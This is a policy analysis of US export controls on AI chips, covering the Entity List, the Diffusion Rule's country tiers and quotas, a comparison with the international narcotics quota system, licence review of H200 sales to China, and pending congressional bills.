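Even one government can treat a company differently on different lists. In June 2026 the US put the memory makers CXMT and YMTC back on its list of Chinese military companies (DIGITIMES, *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips*, 2026). That same month it held back from adding CXMT, DeepSeek and more than 100 others to the Entity List. Li (2026), in *US delays DeepSeek blacklist, exposing AI export-control dilemma*, links the delay to efforts to contain tensions with Beijing.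 These decisions don't strictly contradict each other, because the two lists have different legal effects, but an ally asked to copy the Entity List would still want to know whether a company was left off for lack of evidence or as a diplomatic favour.

A company on the list can ask for removal, and BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare. The American committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. If a group of states copied this rule, any member could block a removal, and mistakes could last for years. Corrections can be quick. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reports that the American distributor Arrow Electronics got approval to resume normal business ten days after it took action. A small company without lawyers in Washington might wait much longer. A better arrangement would give each company a written reason, a deadline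 for a decision and a reviewer from a country that did not propose the listing. Listings could also expire unless members renewed them, as the approvals of G42 and Core42 do.

The UAE rule also shows why approvals need safeguards. Under the rule, BIS will "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. BIS gives no reason in the rule for singling out MGX, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company received a favour.

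Export rules can openly favour a country's own companies. In Malaysia, Amazon can now receive AI chips without a licence, while the French company OVHcloud needs one. The US government may have good reasons to trust companies within its jurisdiction, but France would be unlikely to join a regime whose common rules gave American companies this advantage. Members would have to judge each other's companies by the same published standard, and a government with a stake in a buyer or its main competitor should not have the deciding vote.

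## How could each country or buyer be given a quota?

A buyer who passes every check can still order more chips than a government wants in one place. A quota limits how many chips, or how much computing power, a country or buyer may receive. The most detailed quota system yet written for chips is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) contains the legal text and the government's reasons for it.

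### Three tiers of countries

BIS first required a licence to export 3A090.a chips, the more powerful group on the control list, to any country. It then relaxed the requirement for some countries.

The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments acted against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. A company located and headquartered in this tier could buy any number of chips without a licence. It had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier or rent those companies enough computing power to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

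The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, and the presumption of denial continued for all of them. Every other country, including Switzerland, Poland, India and Brazil, was in the middle tier, and the quotas applied mainly to this tier.

### The country ceiling

Each middle-tier country had a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the ceiling was

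790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its ceiling and refuse them afterwards. A government that promised Washington it would protect the chips could get a ceiling up to twice as high. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a July 2025 copy of the regulations, lists no country that had done so, but by then BIS had said it would scrap the rule.

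Every country had the same quota, whatever its size. India could have had one H100 for about every 29,000 people, and Malta one for every 11. BIS had no method for dividing a country's quota among its buyers. It tried to stop companies from reserving quota they didn't need by requiring a purchase order with each application and limiting most licences to one year instead of the usual four. But a single company with a real order for 50,000 H100s could still have used up a country's whole quota in the first week.

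The rule was also unclear about how to count chips towards the ceiling. BIS called the ceiling a limit on the "installed base", the chips a country has in use, but planned to measure it by adding up the licences BIS had issued. One passage in the introduction describes a separate total for each calendar year, which would have allowed 150,000 H100s over three years. The regulation itself, which is the binding text, keeps a running total from the start of 2025 and so allows only 50,000 over the same period.

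Foreign-owned data centres were another problem. If a French company had applied for a licence to send chips to its data centre in Malaysia, two consecutive paragraphs would have covered the order. The first gives a presumption of approval to any company headquartered in the top tier, and the second applies the ceiling to any delivery to a middle-tier country.

### The allowance for small orders

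A buyer outside the bottom tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s.

The buyer had to certify that it was still within its allowance, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of the shipment. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, the seller also had to tell BIS beforehand. The allowance did not cover sales through distributors. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a Census Bureau notice to exporters, gave these shipments their own code in the electronic export filings, so officials could have added up what each buyer received.

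BIS considered 1,700 H100s far too few to train the most advanced models. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would need almost five years to do 10²⁶ operations. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, then two years later the same chips could get the same result in about seven weeks.

These chips did not count towards the country ceiling, because BIS counted only licensed ones. Thirty unrelated companies in one country could therefore have imported 51,000 H100s in a year without a licence. BIS probably intended this, since thirty small clusters are much less useful for training a leading model than one large one. But the certificate contained no promise about renting the chips out, so one developer could have rented from several of the companies.

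### Validated companies

Companies that wanted more could apply to become validated end users, and BIS split the existing programme for data centres in two.

A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters in the top tier, or an ultimate parent with its headquarters there. A single approval let it build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier, within these limits on its total AI computing power:

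- at most 25 per cent outside the top tier
- at most 7 per cent in any one country outside the top tier
- for American companies, at most 50 per cent outside the United States

An American cloud company with a million H100s could have put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 outside the top tier and no more than 70,000 in a country such as Malaysia. Four such companies could together have put 280,000 in Malaysia, more than five times the country's own ceiling. The percentages therefore affected who owned the chips in Malaysia more than how many there were.

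A national validated end user could come from the middle tier, but needed a separate approval for each country and an agreement between that country's government and Washington. Its ceiling in each country grew on a published schedule:

| Period | Ceiling (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
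| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS estimated that a cluster of this size would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models required. These chips did not count towards the country ceiling either, so by 2027 one validated company could have owned 320,000 H100s in a country whose other licensed buyers shared a ceiling of 50,000.

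In return, both kinds of company had to accept strict security conditions. Server rooms could have no windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. An assessor accredited by an American government programme had to certify computer security each year. People who had worked for the Chinese government, armed forces or intelligence services could not enter unescorted. Companies also had to track their chips in transit, report twice a year how many they had at each site, and stop depending on Chinese manufacturers for advanced chips and network equipment. They needed permission from BIS to train a model above 10²⁶ operations outside the top tier.

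### The case for the quotas and the objections

The Diffusion Rule limited large numbers of chips going to friendly or neutral buyers, whereas earlier American rules had mostly tried to keep even small numbers from dangerous ones. BIS argued that every large cluster abroad is another place from which chips can be diverted or spies can steal a model. Chinese companies had already bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. BIS also wanted time to learn what each generation of models could do, and to develop safeguards, before the largest clusters spread abroad. People in middle-tier countries could still use American models over the internet.

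The law firm Jenner & Block adds in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that the rule was designed to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. This goal concerns industrial policy as much as security.

The security argument supports ceilings on companies better than ceilings on countries. Fifty thousand H100s spread across a hundred banks and hospitals are much less worrying than fifty thousand in one building, but both would use the same share of a country's ceiling. The chips in one building, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The country ceiling was therefore too high to stop a training run at BIS's own threshold, even though it was low enough to annoy many governments.

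European governments had good reason to be annoyed, because only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. A Polish company opening a data centre in Berlin would have needed a licence for chips that a German competitor could buy freely, which is hard to reconcile with a single market. The EU's commissioners for technology and trade responded in January 2025 that the whole EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits.

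Chipmakers also disliked the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) lists Nvidia among its opponents. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that countries forced to choose between the United States and China might choose whichever kept supplying them. China could supply them only if it had chips to spare. Grunewald and Akula estimate that China could make enough memory for about 600,000 H100-class chips in 2026, and twelve countries each buying 50,000 to cover a shortfall would take all of them. Castro's argument is more convincing for the 2030s than for the three years the ceilings covered.

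### A rule that BIS never enforced

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, as the GAO notes, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and, according to the risk-data company Kharon, also criticised it for downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

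The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not replace the Diffusion Rule with another rule that set country quotas. It sent a draft to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations in November 2026. By then it had reintroduced a volume limit in one narrow case, a cap on the number of H200s it may approve for China.

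BIS never refused an order for exceeding a ceiling, so nobody knows whether the ceilings would have reduced diversion, as supporters predicted, or pushed buyers towards Huawei, as critics predicted. The next administration could drop the system with a press release because the United States had written the quotas alone, given most of the world a lower status, and had no partner that would lose anything if the system disappeared.

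### Chips or computing power

A group of states designing its own quotas would first need a unit to measure them in. Counting chips is simple, but it gives buyers a reason to choose the most powerful ones. For example, 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips can do about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as 50,000 H100s.

Counting TPP mostly fixes this but can overstate the computing power of newer chips. Blackwell Ultra scores 60,000 because of its very fast 4-bit arithmetic, so a country could fit only about 13,200 of them under a ceiling of 790 million TPP. At 8 bits, these would do a third less arithmetic than 50,000 H100s, so a country that trains models at 8 bits would lose computing power by buying the newer chips. Measuring every chip at 8 bits for the quota would avoid this, even if the control list kept using the highest score.

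TPP also doesn't account for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but about 43 per cent more memory bandwidth, so a country that filled its ceiling with H200s could generate much more text than one that filled it with H100s. A second ceiling, on total memory bandwidth, would be easy to add because each chip's bandwidth is on its datasheet.

### Yearly deliveries or total stock

A quota can limit what a buyer receives each year (a flow) or what it owns at any one time (a stock). BIS used a flow limit for small orders and a stock limit for national validated end users.

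A hypothetical cloud company in Warsaw starts the year with 3,000 H100s. The flow quota lets the company and its affiliates receive up to 1,700 H100s per calendar year. The stock quota lets them own up to 4,000, rising to 4,800 on 1 July, and does not count chips they can prove they have destroyed.

| Month | What the company wants to do | Flow quota | Stock quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Buy 1,000 H100s | Receives them and has 700 left for the year; owns 4,000 | Receives them and reaches the ceiling; owns 4,000 |
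| June | Take over a rival with 800 H100s, 500 of them delivered this year | The 500 count, which leaves 200; owns 4,800 | Waits until July for the higher ceiling; then owns 4,800 |
| September | Scrap 600 old H100s | Gets no extra room; owns 4,200 | Gets room for 600; owns 4,200 |
| November | Buy 600 H100s | Receives 200; owns 4,400 | Receives all 600; owns 4,800 |

The flow quota looks stricter at the end of the year, but the company can order another 1,700 H100s in January. If it orders that many every year and scraps none, it will own 12,900 after five more years. Under the stock quota, it will still own 4,800 unless the ceiling rises.

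If the aim is to limit the size of the largest cluster, a stock quota is the right choice. It is harder to run than a flow quota, which needs only export records, because officials have to know what happened to every chip after delivery. BIS used flow quotas for small buyers and stock quotas for large ones, which seems sensible.

### Affiliates, retired chips and trading

Any per-company quota gives companies a reason to split themselves up. To prevent this, BIS counted small orders at the level of the ultimate parent, so a group with ten subsidiaries would have had one allowance of 1,700 H100s instead of ten. That wouldn't catch ten front companies that are unrelated on paper. Joint ventures also need a rule. Counting all of a joint venture's chips towards each parent is harsh, but counting half towards each would let two companies build a shared cluster twice as large as either could have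 alone.

BIS intended to stop counting chips against a quota after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". This makes sense for chips that have burned out, but it would also let a company smuggle 500 chips to Shenzhen, report them lost, and get room for 500 more. Validated companies had to report thefts and losses in transit, which would have helped only if somebody investigated. A safer rule would restore quota only for chips whose destruction an inspector had confirmed. Resale should move the chips to the new owner's quota, and leave the country's total unchanged if they stay in the country.

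Trading unused quota would help buyers whose needs change. The Warsaw company could have bought quota from a university for the 400 H100s it lacked in November, and the university could have spent the money on something it needed more. But an investor could buy the quotas of fifty hospitals and build the kind of cluster that the quotas were supposed to prevent. BIS did not provide for trading. If a group of states allowed it, they would have to limit the total quota each buyer could hold, including quota bought from others, and have officials approve the trades.

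### Growth and the reserve

BIS kept the country ceiling flat for three years while the ceiling for national validated companies grew eightfold. Whether a quota should grow depends on its purpose. The computing power used for the top models has more than quadrupled each year. After two years at that pace, a fixed ceiling is less than a sixteenth as large relative to what the leaders use, but better algorithms could have made each chip 36 times as useful. A country with a flat quota therefore falls further behind its competitors each year, yet can build increasingly dangerous models.

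A published schedule of quotas lets companies plan, but it relies on guesses about future technology. BIS set quotas only through 2027 and left later years to an annual review with three other departments. For a group of states, a schedule of two or three years with a vote on each extension would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the old ceiling stays in force when they can't agree. Without that rule, a deadlock would either remove the limit for everyone or cut off supplies.

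Any quota system needs to keep some computing power in reserve for new companies, emergencies and countries whose needs officials misjudged. The Diffusion Rule had no formal reserve, but the US government could double a country's ceiling or validate more companies, which let it use extra chips as a bargaining tool. Other governments are unlikely to accept that. The members could instead hold back perhaps 5 per cent of the total and let a small panel allocate it on published criteria. Neither the country that makes the chips nor the country requesting them would have a vote.

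### Quotas for narcotics

Governments have run a worldwide quota system for morphine and similar drugs for decades. It is now based on the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, though its main elements date from treaties of 1925 and 1931. Nearly every country takes part, including the United States, China and Russia. The International Narcotics Control Board, a body of 13 experts who serve in a personal capacity, oversees it from Vienna.

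Each government estimates its own needs for the coming year, drug by drug. Suppose a country expects its hospitals to use 100 kilograms of morphine and its factories to turn another 20 kilograms into other drugs. It has 25 kilograms in stock and wants 40 at the end of the year. Its total is

100 + 20 + (40 − 25) = 135 kilograms.

The Board examines the estimate and can ask for changes. If the government disagrees, the Board can publish its own figure. It also sets an estimate for any country that doesn't send one. The country may then make and import no more than 135 kilograms, plus whatever it exports. If it needs more, it can file a supplementary estimate with an explanation. If it exceeds its limit by 10 kilograms, its limit for the following year falls by 10 kilograms.

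Each shipment needs an import certificate and a matching export authorisation. The exporting government may issue the authorisation only after seeing the importing government's certificate. One copy of the authorisation travels with the drugs and another goes to the importing government, which returns it with a note of how much arrived. Governments also report their imports and exports to the Board every quarter. If the reports show that a country has received more than its total, the Board can notify the exporting countries, which must then stop shipping to it for the rest of the year unless there is a new estimate or patients urgently need treatment.

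The system has kept legal trade largely separate from the illegal market, and the Board has for years reported very little diversion from legal international shipments. It does much less to limit production outside the system, as the heroin trade shows. It also limits what countries may receive without ensuring that they receive enough. The Lancet Commission on palliative care found in 2017 that low-income countries got 0.1 tonnes of the roughly 299 tonnes of morphine-equivalent opioids distributed worldwide each year. Much of this shortfall comes from prices, a shortage of trained doctors and strict national laws, which a quota does nothing to fix.

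### What would work for chips

The paired documents would work for chips almost unchanged. Malaysia could certify that an order for 500 H100s fits within its ceiling, the exporting country could approve the shipment, and Malaysia could confirm how many arrived. Chips are better suited to this than morphine because each one can carry a serial number. The supplementary estimate and the deduction for exceeding the ceiling would also be useful, since they let a country correct a mistake without renegotiating the whole system.

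Letting countries estimate their own needs would avoid giving India and Malta the same ceiling, and governments would be more likely to accept the result. But the estimates would be hard to check. The International Narcotics Control Board can compare a country's morphine estimate with its number of cancer patients and operations, but nobody knows how much computing power a country needs, and a government with ambitions in AI would have every reason to ask for far more than it needs. Even estimates for medicines can go badly wrong. The United States raised its production quotas for oxycodone for years while deaths from opioid overdoses were rising. Chip quotas would need an independent measure, such as population, the size of the economy or the power available for data centres, and countries would argue over which to use.

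Unlike morphine, which patients use up, a chip keeps working for years after delivery, and its owner can sell it or rent it to someone abroad. So regulators who matched import and export records would know how many chips entered Malaysia but very little about who was using them two years later.

The members of the narcotics system also agree that its purpose is to supply only medicine and research. The United States and China have no such agreement about computing power. A group that used quotas mainly to hold China back could copy the narcotics system's paperwork, but it would lack the Chinese import records that a worldwide system could use to find missing shipments.

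## What has to be approved before chips are shipped?

An American company exporting AI chips needs approval only from the US government, whereas a company exporting morphine needs papers from two governments for every shipment. The chip company can make some sales without applying for approval. The requirements depend on the chip, the destination and the buyer.

### Four grades of approval

| Grade | What the seller does | If officials do nothing |
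|---|---|---|
| Licence exception | Checks that the sale meets published conditions, then ships | The sale goes ahead |
| Notification | Tells BIS and waits for a fixed period | The sale goes ahead |
| Case-by-case review | Applies for a licence | The sale waits |
| Presumption of denial | Applies for a licence and argues for an unusual approval | The sale waits |

BIS formally treats notification as a licence exception with a waiting period, such as the 25 days for chips in 3A090.b. The last column matters a great deal when the agency is short of staff, because a backlog makes a notification system looser, as sales go through unexamined, but makes a licensing system tighter.

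A presumption of denial is close to a ban, mostly because companies don't bother to apply. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved H200-class chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected the change alone to add about 100 applications a year.

### From filing to decision

Suppose an American company wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shenzhen. It applies through SNAP-R, the bureau's online system, and states the chip's code on the control list, the quantity, the price, the intended use, and the name of everyone who will handle or use the chips. An executive order from 1995 then sets a time limit for each step:

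| Step | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| Defense, State and Energy send recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal again | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
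| A department may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

Most applications go no further than the second row. If a department misses its 30-day deadline, BIS may assume that the department has no objection. The chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce official, hears the other departments but decides alone. Commerce can therefore approve a sale that Defense, State and Energy all oppose, unless one of them appeals. Assistant secretaries sit on the Advisory Committee and cabinet secretaries on the Review Board, and both bodies decide by majority vote.

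A decision can take longer than 90 days because the clock stops while BIS waits for more information from the applicant, sends someone to check the buyer abroad, or asks another government for assurances. If BIS intends to refuse, it tells the applicant why and allows 20 days for a reply. The applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the law sharply limits challenges in court.

A licence normally lasts four years and covers a set quantity for named parties. BIS can attach conditions, such as a ban on resale, a requirement to report each delivery or a right to inspect the site.

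### The January 2026 rule for China and Macau

Before January 2026, the Shenzhen application would almost certainly have failed. It now gets case-by-case review if the chip is below two limits, on total processing performance (TPP) and on memory bandwidth, and the exporter can sign a long certificate. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
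|---|---|---|
| Limit | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (does not qualify) | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

The MI325X is so close to the TPP limit that BIS probably set the limit around it. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200's, exceeds both limits.

In the certificate, the exporter has to:

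- report how many of the chips American customers have received, give the chip's specifications and explain any changes to them since launch
- show that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users
- show that total exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will not exceed 50 per cent of what American customers have received for use in the United States
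- confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no barred organisation will use them, even remotely
- describe how the buyer checks its own customers
- list any remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela
- if the buyer rents out the chips, verify that it will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS
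- describe the physical security of the site
- have an independent American laboratory test every shipment

The laboratory tests a sample of the chips, which it chooses itself. It must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

BIS also requires the chip to be on sale already in the United States, so that nobody designs a new one for the Chinese market to fit the limits. The volume cap would prevent this anyway, because it limits shipments to China to half of the chip's US sales, and a chip made only for China has no US sales.

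The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that chips already in a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore. A Chinese company can therefore get a licence for H200s more easily in Shenzhen than for its data centre in Singapore. This difference is hard to explain on security grounds, since American officials can inspect a site in Singapore much more easily, and it makes more sense as a way of collecting money.

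### The 25 per cent payment

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow the sales in exchange for a 25 per cent share, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The American Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The government instead put a 25 per cent duty on imports of these chips. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the duty applies to chips made abroad that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers, but not to chips for American data centres.

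The H200 is made in Taiwan, but it is eligible for the case-by-case policy only if it is shipped from the United States, where it must also undergo the laboratory test. The 25% duty applies when the chip enters the United States. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 per chip, the duty would be $6,750, but it is based on the value declared at import, which could be lower than the final price.

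In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD had already agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the weaker H20 and MI308 chips to China. Neither payment reduces the risk that a buyer will misuse the chips.

### How large is the cap?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), estimated that the 50 per cent cap would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. The number is so high because the cap counts every chip that American customers have received since the model went on sale. By the end of 2025 they had mostly moved on to Blackwell. IFP's figures show recorded sales of H100s and H200s falling from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. If BIS had based the cap on current sales, it would have allowed at most

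23,000 × 4 ÷ 2 = 46,000 chips a year,

and probably fewer, since some of those 23,000 were H100s or went to other countries. The choice of period therefore changed the cap about twentyfold.

IFP calculates that a million imported chips would give Chinese companies about four times the computing power that China's own factories could supply in 2026. Grunewald and Akula's estimate of domestic supply is higher, with enough memory for 600,000 H100-class chips. By that estimate, the imports would still exceed domestic production, but by less than a factor of two.

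### The supply test

IFP's main criticism is that BIS requires the exporter to certify that American customers will not lose out, but gives no method for determining this. IFP proposed a method that separates chips Nvidia already has in stock from chips it has yet to make.

For existing stock, IFP found only weak public evidence of harm. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, so few American companies seemed to want them at the going price. But online prices in the United States were about $30,000 to $34,000, so a buyer there might have bought some at $27,000. IFP would count even one such buyer as a diversion. This standard is very strict, but the rule's wording is nearly as strict, since it refers to "any delay" in filling "any existing or new orders".

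The evidence on new production is much stronger. An H200 needs three things that were sold out for much or all of 2026: high-end silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. The H200 and the B200 even use the same memory stacks, six for an H200 and eight for a B200. The memory for 100,000 H200s would therefore be enough for

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s.

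Comparing their total TPP gives

(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,800) ≈ 1.7.

American buyers would lose about 1.7 units of computing power for each unit that China gained. This assumes that nobody can produce more of this memory and that the B200s would otherwise have gone to American customers. Both assumptions were reasonable in early 2026. About three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and in March Nvidia reportedly moved factory capacity from the H200 to its newest chips to meet American demand.

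On this reading, no newly made H200 could have passed the supply test in 2026. But the exporter certifies that capacity "will not be diverted", which refers to the future, so a company that makes the chips before applying can truthfully say that filling the order takes no capacity from anyone. Nvidia had already made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March. BIS could close this gap by asking when the chips were made and what else the factory could have produced, and IFP drafted such questions for BIS.

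### What was approved and what arrived

BIS doesn't normally publish licence applications, because the law treats them as confidential. The 2026 figures are public only because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to release them on 19 November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and approvals for more than 879,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals covered six months.

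BIS approved about a quarter of what companies asked for. The approved total combines Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so it can't be compared directly with the cap on a single model, but it is within the range IFP calculated for the H200. It is also slightly below IFP's estimate of Nvidia's stock, about 950,000 including the new production, so Nvidia could in principle have filled its share without making any more chips.

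Tencent and its subsidiaries got approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Some of these buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. Approving the others did not break the January rule, which excludes military end users and companies on the Entity List but does not mention the Pentagon's list. A reader could still reasonably think that the words "not for military use" on the certificate excluded companies on the Pentagon's list.

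In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was China's own case-by-case approval of imports. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James (2026)) reports that each company had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips kept there could still qualify for case-by-case review, unlike chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

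When the committee published its figures in November, it was still unclear how many of the approved chips had arrived. If all of them had, the 25 per cent duty would have raised nearly $6 billion, at $27,000 per chip. Approval figures are a poor guide to how much computing power a country has gained, so a regime that published only approvals would mislead its members.

### The worldwide plan of March 2026

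The January rule covered one destination, but a draft reported in the press in March 2026 would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere. Scrutiny would have increased with the size of the order, at thresholds of about 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. Orders below the lowest threshold would have had a fairly simple review. For the largest orders, the buyer's government would have had to give security guarantees and possibly invest in American AI.

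BIS withdrew the draft the same month and has not published a replacement. Matching the review to the size of the order was still sensible, because it would have let officials spend an hour on a university's 50 chips and several months on a cluster large enough to train a leading model. BIS would have had to add up purchases by parent company, as under the Diffusion Rule, to stop buyers from splitting their orders. The demand for investment is harder to defend, because how much a country builds in the United States doesn't show whether it can keep 200,000 chips secure.

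### Approval by agreement in the Gulf

The United States had already used this approach with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, negotiating a separate AI agreement with each after President Trump's visit in May 2025. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, the Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At a TPP of 60,000 per chip, each company's allowance was 2.1 billion TPP, over two and a half times what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole middle-tier country.

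For the UAE, the list of approved buyers replaced individual licences in July 2026. Saudi Arabia was not part of that change.

An agreement between governments has advantages over separate licences. The host government can send inspectors, prosecute smugglers and change its own laws, none of which a private buyer can promise. Officials also examine a country's enforcement once, in depth, instead of guessing at it in every application. But the two governments negotiate in private and bargain over chips together with other things they want, such as investment or diplomatic support. Under the March draft, every country would at least have known in advance what a large order required. The Emirati terms aren't public, so countries such as Poland or India can't offer to meet them.

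### What Congress is doing

Members of Congress have tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The first serious attempt was the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia lobbied against it with support from the White House, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. The supply certificate in the January rule is based on the same central idea, and IFP links the certificate to the same campaign in Congress.

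The AI OVERWATCH Act has got further. The version Mast introduced in the House in December 2025 would have let Congress review and block individual chip licences, much as it can with arms sales. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the act into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval the sponsors needed.

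By 9 December, the House's final version of the defence bill contained the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills: the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips after export, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. According to the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Congress was expected to pass the package within days, but the package was not yet law.

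The act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. This would change little at first, because those chips exceed the January limits and already face a presumption of denial. The H200, a generation older, could still be sold to China with case-by-case approval. But the act would prevent the administration from loosening the rules for Blackwell as it did for the H200, when a presidential announcement in December 2025 and a BIS rule the following month made approval possible where refusal had been nearly certain.

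### What individual review gains and loses

The best argument for reviewing sales one by one is that a fixed rule has to treat different buyers the same way. An official reviewing each sale can approve chips for a cancer hospital, refuse them to a company with the same postal address and a worse history, and require a third buyer to accept inspections. The government also learns things from applications that it would not otherwise know. Nobody in Washington had a firm figure for how many chips companies hoped to send to China until the companies asked to sell 3.4 million.

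Careful review takes time and staff. In fiscal year 2023, BIS handled almost 38,000 licence applications for goods of every kind, taking 38 days on average. In August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at the agency had left thousands of applications stuck, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years. BIS has since taken on the H200 applications and, from November 2026, licences for chips going to five more countries.

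The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects 100 extra applications a year under the January rule, and its paperwork estimate allows 28.3 extra hours for all of them, or 17 minutes each. That can only cover filling in a form. An exporter also has to trace American orders, factory capacity and the buyer's remote customers, and BIS then has to check the answers. At $27,000 per chip, a single licence for 100,000 H200s would cover $2.7 billion worth of chips, about fourteen times the agency's 2025 budget.

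The speed of approval is also a political choice. While ordinary exporters waited, Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Outsiders can't tell whether there was a good reason for the hurry, because the files are secret and the courts can rarely review them. The 25 per cent duty makes this worse, because the government can earn about $6,750 on each chip it approves, which gives it a reason to approve sales that is unrelated to security.

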